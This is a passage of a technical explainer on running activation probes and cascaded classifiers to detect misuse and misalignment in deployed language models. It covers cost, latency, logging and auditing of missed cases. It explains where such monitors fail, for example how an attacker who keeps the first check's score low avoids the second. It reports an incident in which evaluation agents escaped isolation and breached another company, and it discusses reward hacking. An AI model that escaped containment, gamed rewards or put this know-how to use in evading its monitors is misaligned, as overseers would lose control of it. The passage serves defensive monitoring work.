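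The 0.1% figure for a probe is high. The calculation for Gemma gives about a seventy-fifth of that, even when the probe reads every layer. The retrained layer takes more than one layer's worth of computation because it needs an added question, which has to pass through the rest of the model. If the question accounts for 3 of the 4.25 percentage points, the layer itself accounts for 1.25, or one layer in 80.

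These rankings might not hold against a determined attacker. The people who wrote the test attacks were trying to defeat other safeguards on Claude 3.5 models and had no access to these monitors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### Measured delays

Gao timed the capture of one layer's activations in the 7-billion-parameter model from the AgentDojo experiment. With one request at a time, a pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds, and the capture added no measurable delay. With eight requests at a time, it added a delay of 0.067%. These measurements don't include scoring the activations, and they don't show how much delay would come from reading every layer of a much larger model.

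*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports how long four detectors took to score answers from Llama 2 7B. The detectors use activations from all 32 of the model's layers to identify made-up answers. Once the activations were available, scoring an answer took between 1.6 and 6.7 milliseconds, while the model took an average of 4.33 seconds to write one. Even the slowest detector, a small transformer, therefore added only about 0.15% to the time per answer.

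A separate text classifier can cause a longer delay if the model has to wait for it. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a baseline in which a guard model screens each prompt before the Llama model starts. The probes avoided the extra model call and needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes of memory at peak, while the set-ups with a guard model needed 8.0 to 22.8. The difference in delay comes partly from running the models in sequence. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) point out that a small classifier can run alongside the main model and need not delay the first word.

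### Moving and holding the numbers

A linear probe performs only two operations on each number it reads, so fetching the numbers can easily take longer than the arithmetic. The amount of data to move depends on where the scoring happens. At two bytes per number, the activations from all layers of Gemma 3 27B come to about 667 kilobytes per token. A server handling 14,000 tokens a second would have to send out 9.3 gigabytes a second to score the activations elsewhere. Scoring them on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model would reduce this to 56 kilobytes a second, at one four-byte score per token.

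In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a tool built to export activations. It slowed the processing of stored texts by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving at moderate load by about 6% on average. Existing tools with similar access added 2 to 15 times as much delay.

The connection between the GPUs and the computer's main memory limits how fast activations can be exported. When the model produces them faster than the connection can carry them, the software has to delay the model or skip some requests. Yu and colleagues let the operator choose. Skipping is reasonable for research, but a safety monitor that skipped requests would leave some traffic unchecked when the server was busiest.

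A monitor also takes up memory that the server could use for conversations. For every token it processes, the server stores intermediate results in the key-value cache for attention to reuse. With less room for this cache, the server can handle only fewer or shorter conversations at once. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their circuits together and kept 97% to 98% of the server's normal speed and 99.8% of its cache capacity. The overhead was this low because each circuit reads so little, so the result doesn't carry over to 1,000 full-width probes.

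### What serving software does to the activations

In a research notebook, a few lines of code can save a model's activations. Commercial servers use faster software that wasn't designed to do this. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, gives no access to important internal states, and offers a plug-in that adds this access. Yu and colleagues' tool, which works with vLLM, took 11,000 lines of code.

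Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the work for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. The company modified SGLang, another open-source server, to save one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens of text. To do this, it had to deal with several features that make the server fast.

The server batches requests by merging their tokens into one long list. Requests of five, two and three tokens become ten rows, and the monitor needs a record that rows 6 and 7 belong to the second user. If that record is wrong, one user's harmful text could count against another. The server also cuts long prompts into pieces and processes them in separate passes, so the monitor has to carry its running score from one piece to the next.

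**Splitting across chips.** Kimi runs on eight GPUs, each holding a slice of every layer's weights. Partway through a layer, each GPU has only part of the result. Goodfire reads the residual stream just after the GPUs combine their parts, so it needs no extra step to gather the full activation. Other servers place different layers on different chips. A linear probe on all layers suits that arrangement because it sums a separate score from each layer. Each chip can add up the scores for its own layers and pass on a single number.

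To save time, a server can record a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replay it for each new token, but an ordinary Python hook interrupts the replay. Goodfire left out support for these recordings because it was reading finished texts, where they matter less. They matter more for a monitor that scores answers as the model writes them. Yu and colleagues avoid the interruption by making the capture of the signal one of the recorded operations.

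Goodfire's software copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and separate processes move it to main memory and then to disk while the model keeps running. Eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second this way, and ten such groups would finish collecting the research data in about six hours. Goodfire does not give the speed without activation capture, so the overhead is unknown. Live monitoring would also differ from this job because it would need to score the activations but not save them.

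Reading an activation can slightly change the model's output. A server often fuses several calculations into one, and reading a value partway through can force it to round an intermediate result. In tests on a small Qwen model, Yu and colleagues found that reading the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but reading some of attention's internal values changed it.

When a new request begins with text the server has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, the server can reuse the key-value cache and skip computing activations for those tokens. If 3,000 tokens come from the cache and 200 are new, a probe that averages over tokens would score only the last 200 and could miss a harmful passage in the first 3,000.

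A team can solve this by saving the probe's running state with the cached text. For an attention probe, the state is two numbers per head, and the update described above continues from there. The saved state works only with the version of the probe that produced it, so if the team changes the probe, the server has to process the old text again or the new probe will miss it. This matters less for a probe that reads only the last token, because that token's activation already depends on the cached text through attention.

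**Quantisation.** Developers often store a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the activations a little at every layer. In the three-number example from the beginning, the activation (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) had a score of 0.62. Rounded to multiples of 0.3, it becomes (0.6, −0.9, 2.1) and the score rises to 0.68, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.65. Real quantisation is much finer, but small shifts can still matter when the threshold is set to make false alarms very rare. The safest course is to train the probe and set its threshold on activations from the quantised model that will serve users. If that isn't possible, the team can run the same texts through both versions and compare the alarms.

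### Before, during or after the answer

The delay a user notices depends mostly on whether the server waits for the monitor. Suppose a model answers a harmless-looking prompt with 600 tokens, written at 50 tokens a second, and the harmful part starts after token 300. A probe needs 16 harmful tokens to raise an alarm, and a further check by a text classifier takes one second.

| Arrangement | Extra wait for the first word | Tokens the user receives |
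|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt only | almost none | 600 |
| Probe during the answer, stops at once | almost none | 316 |
| The same, with the text shown 16 tokens late | 0.32 seconds | 300 |
| Probe during the answer, which continues during the further check | almost none | 366 |
| Any monitor after the answer | none | 600 |

Checking the prompt can prevent the whole answer if the prompt reveals the harm, and it doesn't have to delay the user much. A probe on a middle layer can produce its score before the later layers have produced the first word. If a slower classifier also has to approve the prompt, the server can start generating the answer and withhold the text until the classifier finishes. This wastes some computation on answers that the server then blocks, but harmful requests are rare.

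A probe can produce its score while the model generates the next token. A separate classifier's score arrives later, by at least the time the classifier takes to run one pass. Showing the text slightly late makes up for a short lag and barely inconveniences the user, because the delay occurs only once, before the text starts to appear at its normal speed.

A monitor that runs after the model has answered can use a slower and better check, but it can't take the answer back. It can still prevent later harm if somebody acts on the alarm, for example by suspending the account, which helps against attacks that take many attempts. When paid attackers tested Anthropic's current system, the only serious weakness they found took 30 hours to discover, which would leave time to respond to earlier alarms. An attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts would be harder to stop this way.

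For an agent, a check needs to finish before the next action that nobody can undo. In the example of the leaked access key, the software could hold every network command for a one-second check and let the agent read and edit files without waiting. A task with 40 steps, three of them network commands, would then take three seconds longer, instead of the 40 seconds added by checking every step. A delayed check would be enough for the file edits if the company can restore the old versions, but it would flag an upload only after the key had left the company.

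## How are signals combined under a fixed budget?

Few developers can afford to run their most accurate check on every exchange. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a cheap check sees all the traffic and passes only some of it to an expensive one. The share that it passes on is the escalation rate, e. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange and the expensive one costs c₂, the average cost per exchange is

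c₁ + e × c₂.

Anthropic's first cascade used two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averaged about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first classifier. Even with no escalation, the cascade would have used 0.33 units. A probe uses almost no compute, so the compute used by a cascade that starts with one depends almost entirely on how much traffic the probe escalates.

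### Why the first check may raise many alarms but must miss few

In a cascade, the second check runs only on exchanges that the first check flags. A false alarm from the first check therefore triggers one extra check, while a harmful exchange that the first check misses is not checked again. If the first check detects a share d₁ of the harmful exchanges, and the second detects a share d₂ of the harmful ones it receives, the cascade detects a share d₁ × d₂ of all harmful exchanges.

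The figures below are invented and assume a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. For each exchange it checks, the probe uses 0.001 units of the budget and the text classifier uses 1. The classifier flags 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Probe's threshold | Harmful exchanges escalated | Harmless exchanges escalated | Average cost | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
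|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 0.006 | 57 | 50 |
| Medium | 85% | 2% | 0.021 | 81 | 200 |
| Low | 98% | 6% | 0.061 | 93 | 600 |
| No probe | – | – | 1 | 95 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to low catches 36 more of the 100 harmful exchanges. The cascade then uses ten times as much compute, but still only 6% of what running the classifier on everything would take. The last column is probably too optimistic because it is calculated as if the classifier were as accurate on escalated exchanges as on any others. A harmless exchange that the probe wrongly flags is likely to be harder for the classifier too.

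Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used different data to set the two thresholds in their text-only cascade. They set the first so that the classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, which limits misses. They set the second so that the classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations, which limits false alarms.

The first check can have a different target from the second. In systems that OpenAI described in 2025, the first tier is a fast classifier that determines only whether the content concerns biology. This is a reasonable first check if harmful requests are recognisably about biology and most traffic is not. The same classifier would be useless as an alarm because it would flag ordinary questions from biology students.

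A cascade gives an attacker an easier target, because anyone who can keep the first check's score low never faces the second, however good it is. Testing the second check alone would not reveal this weakness, so a team has to let people attack the whole cascade.

### Anthropic's production system

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. When its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two totals, before the sigmoid:

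z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The researchers measured the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated.

The paper compares four systems. A "serious weakness" in the table is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

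| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate prompt and answer classifiers) | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

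The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the text-only cascade. Part of the 40-fold reduction came from a newer text classifier and more efficient software, which had already cut the compute needed to check everything by a factor of three, from 150% to about 50%. Escalating 5.5% of traffic to that classifier should use about 2.75%, which is close to the published 3.5%. The cascade with the probe therefore accounts for the remaining factor of about 14.

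The probe didn't reduce refusals either. The often-quoted drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% is relative to a system Anthropic had published earlier. The previous-generation system in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the other two text-only systems refused slightly less than the one with the probe.

Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, and no attack obtained answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. This rate of serious weaknesses is the lowest in the table, but it is based on only one weakness. The text-only cascade had five in 569,000 attempts. If the two cascades were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about half the time. The evidence supports the claim that the probe made the system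 much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of protection, but there is too little evidence to show that it made the system stronger.

A paid programme can also miss attacks. No paid attacker found an attack that worked on every question against the text-only cascade either, but experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In an earlier experiment on recorded attacks, the same kind of cascade let fewer attacks through than the Haiku-based classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, a hundredfold reduction implies that the cascade escalated about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic escalates 5.5% in production, so it saves less compute.

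### Google's cascade

Google DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues treat a prompt as harmless if it scores at or below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores at or above the upper one. A language model classifies the prompts in between. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95, for example, a prompt scoring 0.04 would pass, one scoring 0.99 would raise an alarm at once, and one scoring 0.5 would go to the language model.

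Anthropic's probe can't refuse a request until the text classifier has contributed to the score. Google's probe can refuse one on its own, which avoids language-model calls on the clearest attacks but leaves nothing to correct the probe when it mistakes a harmless request for a clear attack.

When the cascade deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide, so the advantage over Flash might be due to chance. The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

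A cascade of two monitors can in principle outperform the better one if they make different mistakes. Flash raised more false alarms than the selected probe on the short hard negatives, while the probe missed more of the attacks rewritten as stories. Using the probe's result only when its score is extreme, and Flash's otherwise, could remove some of Flash's false alarms while still using Flash to classify the story attacks.

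The paper also reports that a cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. But deferring 8% of cases would cost at least 8% as much as Flash alone, or about one-twelfth, if the deferred prompts were of average length. The deferral rate and the reported cost may come from different thresholds, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average. Length matters because some of Google's test prompts have over 900,000 tokens, and a language model needs at least as much compute to read one of them as to read 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A team budgeting for a cascade should therefore measure the share of tokens it defers as well as the share of requests.

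Both companies designed their cascades to stop misuse by users. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that neither addresses misalignment, including the risk that a model learns to evade its probes through reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI uses a longer cascade to look for misbehaviour by its own models. Its account, published on 29 October 2026, describes activation probes as Layer 0, a model-based reviewer as Layer 1, an investigative agent as Layer 2 and automated investigation as Layer 3, followed by a human response.

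According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that causes false alarms. The reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it finds something suspicious, the investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the last automated layer in sensitive work compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

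With more stages, the cost formula gains more terms:

c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₁e₂c₃ + …

If the probes escalate 10% of activity and the reviewer forwards 2% of that, the investigative agent receives 0.2% of all activity. Each investigation could then cost 50 times as much as a review, and investigations would still cost no more in total than reviews.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI gives the reason: the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. If the probes escalate a share e, the share that reaches the reviewer becomes

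e + 0.05 × (1 − e).

At Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5%, a sample like this would raise the reviewer's share to 10.2%, nearly doubling the reviewer's workload. The reviewer would still see only one in twenty of the cases that the probes miss. That is poor protection against a single dangerous act, but it can reveal a kind of behaviour that the probes miss. If they missed 20 similar cases, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

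The largest reinforcement-learning runs and the staff's use of Codex skip this layer because of "the sensitivity of the probes", according to NDTV Profit. This may mean that the probes would escalate most of this activity anyway. A cascade saves compute only while e is below 1 − c₁/c₂, so a first check that flags nearly everything uses more compute than it saves. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes between reviews.

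Diario TI reports that in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations. It later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors and found that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This reconstruction is OpenAI's, and nobody has published an independent check of it.

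The other case happened live in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

Both results are for the whole system, so they do not give the accuracy of the probes. If the September training run skipped the probes, as OpenAI's largest runs now do, the probes contributed nothing to that detection. The results support layered monitoring of agents, but they do not show that OpenAI's probes would work as well on their own.

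The budget also determines which activity a company monitors. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It says it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. This works only to the extent that the layers fail on different cases.

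### Which cases should get the expensive check?

Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025) on the best ways to combine several monitors under a fixed budget. With one signal that uses little of the budget and one check that uses much more, the allocation can be derived from how harmful the errors are.

Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its cheap score. Without a further check, the system can let the exchange through, at an expected cost of p × C_M, or flag it, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, where C_M is the cost of a miss and C_F that of a false alarm. It will choose whichever is lower. A perfect check would remove that cost, so the check is worth

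min(p × C_M, (1 − p) × C_F).

Suppose that a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 10 and a check costs 0.1.

| Probability of harm | Best decision without a check | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | let through | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | let through | 1.0 |
| 1% | flag | 9.9 |
| 50% | flag | 5.0 |
| 95% | flag | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | flag | 0.01 |

A check is worth running when its value is more than 0.1, which here means a probability of harm between 0.01% and 99%. This range gives two thresholds on the low-compute score, like Google's. Checks are most valuable for exchanges with about a 1% chance of being harmful, because letting the exchange through and flagging it have almost equal expected losses there. An exchange with a 50% chance is more uncertain, but the system should flag it even without a check, so a check can only prevent a false alarm.

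If the budget doesn't cover every worthwhile check, the team should rank the exchanges by the value of checking each one per unit of budget, then check them in that order until the budget runs out. If checking a document uses 20 times as much of the budget as checking a short message, the check must be 20 times as valuable for the document to rank equally.

Real checks make mistakes, which lowers these values. The team also has to estimate p from labelled traffic, since a raw probe score is not a probability. The rule relies entirely on the probe. If an unfamiliar kind of harm gets a very low score, its estimated p will be close to zero and the rule will never select it for a check. A random sample like OpenAI's is the only part of the budget that doesn't depend on the probe being right, although it looks wasteful under this rule.

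### What a second signal adds

The other way to use a budget is to add another signal. The best one to add is the signal that catches the most cases the existing signals miss, which may not be the one with the highest detection rate.

Suppose signal A catches 800 of 1,000 harmful cases and the team has budget for one more signal. Signals B and C would use the same amount of the budget and add the same number of false alarms.

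| Signal | Cases caught alone | Also caught by A | Added to A | Total with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 780 | 740 | 40 | 840 |
| C | 500 | 380 | 120 | 920 |

C is a better addition to A than B is, even though C is much weaker on its own. C catches 60% of the 200 cases that A misses, and B catches 20%.

The team should also compare adding each signal with simply lowering A's threshold. A second signal brings its own false alarms, and A might catch more harm if the team allowed it that many extra false alarms instead. If a lower threshold would let A catch 850 cases at the same total false-alarm rate, B is not worth adding, but C still is.

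These totals assume that an alarm from either signal counts. In a strict cascade, the second signal has to confirm the first, so only cases that both catch would raise an alarm. A followed by B would catch 740 cases, and A followed by C only 380. A signal that catches different cases from the first is therefore useful in parallel but poorly suited to confirming alarms, unless the team lowers the thresholds.

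### Do probes and text classifiers miss different attacks?

To test this, Cunningham and colleagues used a probe and two text classifiers, one based on Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of its size, to score recorded attacks against Claude. They ranked the attacks by each monitor's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The two text classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the Haiku-based classifier's.

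A monitor misses the attacks it gives low scores, so two monitors that rank attacks similarly tend to miss the same ones. As the rankings would suggest, averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped far more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

The researchers chose the weight for each average using the same attacks as in the comparison, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe, since equal weights did almost as well. The probe and the text classifiers learned from the same kind of data, so different training data can't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the probe reads the computation of the model under attack, while both text classifiers process the conversation separately.

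Adding a signal that uses a different kind of input does not always help. In Gao's audit, combining the probe with the text baseline helped on the high-stakes messages but hardly at all on refusals.

Anthropic has since added another signal, a short safety assessment that Claude writes after each response, which includes a priority for human review. The assessment is text rather than an activation reading, but it saves compute in a similar way because the server has already processed the conversation and stored the results. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Claude Fable 5, the assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

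Those percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they show how well self-assessment could replace it but not how much it would add, since even a copy of the stronger classifier would score 100% and detect nothing new. Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment has, since June, revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is better evidence for adding it as a new layer. They also used it to improve Anthropic's other classifiers, a benefit that a count of extra alarms would not include.

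The same standard applies to probes that a company buys. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) claims that models have a clear internal signal when they reward hack, or cheat on a task to earn reward, and that probes can detect this efficiently, in real time and at scale. These are a vendor's claims about its own technology. A customer that already uses a language model to read its agents' transcripts should test the probes on its own traffic and count how many cases of cheating they catch that the transcript reader missed. Accurately detecting cheating that the agent openly describes in its reasoning would add little for such a customer beyond saving compute.

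### Averaging scores or accepting either alarm

A team that runs two signals can accept an alarm from either one or combine their scores, and these two rules can give different results for the same exchange. The table uses Anthropic's weights with invented scores and thresholds. The first rule raises an alarm if either signal scores above 2. The second runs the classifier only if the probe scores above 0, then raises an alarm if the weighted total is above 1.5.

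| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Alarm from either | Weighted total | Alarm from the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless lecture about toxins | 3.0 | −2.0 | yes | 0.75 | no |
| Attack that looks slightly suspicious to both | 1.8 | 1.8 | no | 1.8 | yes |
| Attack that only the classifier detects | −1.0 | 5.0 | yes | not computed | no |

The weighted total clears the lecture, because the classifier's low score outweighs the probe's mistakenly high one. It also catches the second exchange, where both scores are elevated but neither is high. The last exchange is missed because the probe didn't pass it to the classifier, a filtering step that saves compute. Its weighted total would have been 1.7, enough for an alarm. Running both signals on all traffic would have caught it, but would have required the compute to run the classifier on every exchange.

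The weighted total needs scores on comparable scales. If a team retrains the probe and its typical scores double, the probe will contribute about twice as much to the total even though the weights haven't changed. The team then has to choose the weights and the threshold again.

### Choosing a set of signals

Starting with the best signal and then adding the one that helps most is a sensible method, but it does not always find the best set. Suppose that B and C in the earlier example share 320 catches. Together they catch 780 + 500 − 320 = 960 cases, compared with 920 for A and C. Those 960 would then include every case that A catches, so adding A to B and C would catch no more cases, even though A is the best single signal.

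When there are only a few candidate signals, a team can test every combination. Ten signals make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and comparing them takes little compute once the team has saved every signal's score on the same cases. But the best of these 165 combinations will have scored well partly by luck, so the team should choose the combination on one part of the data and measure its performance on another.

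The number of harmful cases limits how reliable such a comparison can be, because only the cases that the existing signals miss show what a new signal adds. With 50 harmful cases in the same proportions as above, A would miss ten. B would catch two of those, and C would catch six others. If B and C were equally good at catching A's misses, C would still lead by at least this much by chance about one time in seven. A team can improve the comparison by collecting more cases that its current monitors miss, for example by paying people to try to get past them.

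Compute is seldom the main constraint when the candidates are all probes, because even twenty linear probes use a tiny fraction of the monitored model's compute. But if each probe had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1% and any one could raise an alarm, together the twenty would flag 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of harmless exchanges. That may be acceptable if each alarm triggers a text classifier. If people review the alarms, a million exchanges would give them about 20,000 false alarms, and the team would have to raise the thresholds or drop the probes that catch little that the others miss.

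## What should be logged so that a failing signal is noticed?

A probe that misses harm raises no alarm, so nobody notices the miss unless the team also logs traffic that looked harmless. A log has four main uses, and they need different records.

- **Investigating an alarm.** The reviewer needs the text, the passage where the score was highest, and the system's response.
- **Estimating misses.** The team needs a random sample of exchanges that raised no alarm, with their text and the chance that each had of entering the sample.
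- **Detecting drift**, a gradual change in the traffic or in the signal. This takes the score of every exchange, with its date, its product, and the versions of the model and probe. It doesn't take any text.
- **Training a new probe on old traffic.** The team needs labelled text, and either the saved activations or a way to compute them again.

### Scores, text or activations?

The table shows the storage needed for a billion tokens from a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at two bytes per number.

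| What the team keeps for each token | Bytes per token | Total for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 4 | 4 GB |
| The token itself, as its number in the vocabulary | 4 | 4 GB |
| The activation at one layer | 8,192 | 8 TB |
| The activations at all layers | 376,832 | 377 TB |

Real volumes are similar. When Goodfire saved the activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, the compressed files took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

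It is usually better to store the tokens and recompute the activations when somebody needs them, because the tokens take up about 2,000 times less space than one layer's activations. Recomputing the activations for a billion tokens would take about 20 hours at the speed Goodfire reached on eight GPUs. The model processes the stored prompt and answer in one pass, without generating the answer again, which gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences.

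This works only if the team has kept everything that determined the activations: the exact weights, their number format, any developer instructions the user never saw, and the tokens as the model processed them. Plain text is not quite enough, because a model sometimes writes a word as two tokens when the software would normally encode it as one.

Old model versions take up much less space than stored activations. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at two bytes each, so ten old versions would need about a fifteenth of the space required to store one layer's activations for a billion tokens.

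Token scores are also worth keeping for a while. A team can use them to check, without rerunning the model, how a different threshold, or a maximum instead of a mean, would have worked on last month's traffic. For an attention probe with ten heads, this requires storing 20 numbers per token, or 80 GB for a billion tokens.

### Stored activations are a copy of the text

Deleting users' conversations and keeping only the activations does little to protect those users, because people can often turn the activations back into text.

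*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at their last token. The proof covers standard language models with randomly chosen starting weights and ordinary training. The paper also presents a program that recovers prompts from the activations of a single layer. Because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, the program can find the first token by trying candidates until one reproduces the stored activation, then do the same for each later token. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 trials, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take 32,000²⁰.

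The program recovered every token of 100 prompts from the small model GPT-2, in about 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every token from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights stored in four bits. The prompts had only 10 or 20 tokens. The program needs the model's weights and the activation at every position, and a developer that logs a full layer has both.

Longer texts can also be reconstructed from activations. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. They also tested what a safety auditor could recover with access to a model's activations but not its weights. In that setting, a second model trained to translate activations into text scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

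Storing the numbers less precisely doesn't solve the problem. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that no two prompts had identical last-token activations after rounding to eight bits, and only a modest number did after rounding to four. Coarser rounding and longer prompts brought the activations closer together, however, and recovering a prompt from its activations isn't necessarily easy even when they are distinct.

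Adding random noise has a similar weakness. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 noise settings, and none gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. On Mistral 7B, one kind of noise cut an attacker's success at picking out the right text from at least 93% to 7%, but success rose to 100% when the attacker allowed for the shape of the noise. Bell measured usefulness by how well the model could still predict the next token. A probe may need less information than that, so noise could be more practical for a log kept only to train probes.

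Nikolaou and colleagues argue that systems which store activations should have the same data-protection duties as systems which store prompts. This is their reading of the law, not a court's, but it is a sensible rule for a team to adopt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) likewise concludes that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text. Only people who may read a conversation should have access to its activations, and the team should delete both on the same day. An outside company that receives the activations to build a probe has in effect received the conversations.

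Scores reveal much less, but somebody with the model, the probe and a precise score for every token might be able to check guesses about the text, because a four-byte score has about 4 billion possible values. One rounded score per exchange avoids most of this risk. A team could keep the rounded scores for a year, the token scores and the text of ordinary traffic for 30 days, and the text of confirmed misuse until the investigation ends. These periods are examples, and the law or a contract may require shorter ones.

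### Auditing traffic that raised no alarm

The direct way to look for harmful exchanges that a signal missed is to review a random sample of those that raised no alarm. OpenAI does this with 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. Even if a large sample contains no harm, the signal could still have missed many harmful exchanges.

If a random sample of n unflagged exchanges contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share of all unflagged exchanges is about 3/n. For a sample of 100,000, the bound is 0.003%, so the monitor could still be missing up to 30,000 harmful exchanges in a billion. If it correctly flagged 20,000 harmful exchanges in the same billion, its detection rate could be as low as 20,000 / 50,000, or 40%.

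The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise all the harm they see. If they recognise only 80% of it, the same clean sample allows up to 37,500 misses.

A team can find more misses by reviewing more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. In this invented example, a billion exchanges raised no alarm, and the team can review 100,000 of them.

| Score | Exchanges | Misses among them | Reviews, spread evenly | Expected finds | Reviews, concentrated near the threshold | Expected finds |
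|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Middle | 90 million | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Low | 900 million | 1,800 | 90,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 | 0.04 |

The even sample would find about two misses and the concentrated one about 53, enough to show what kinds of harm the probe misses. To estimate the total number of misses, the team has to weight each one found by the number of exchanges it represents. A miss found just below the threshold represents 10 million / 50,000 = 200 exchanges, and one found in the middle group represents 3,000. The expected number found in these two groups gives an estimate of 50 × 200 + 3 × 3,000 = 19,000 misses, which is correct for those groups.

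The concentrated sample is a weaker check on exchanges that the probe scores low. If reviewers find no harm in the 20,000 low-scoring exchanges they read, up to 135,000 misses could remain in that group, compared with 30,000 under the even sample. A new kind of attack that the probe doesn't detect at all would be in this group, so the team should always spend part of its review budget there. It can also choose some of the low-scoring exchanges by other means, such as user complaints or a text classifier that doesn't depend on the probe.

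### Why the number of alarms is a poor guide

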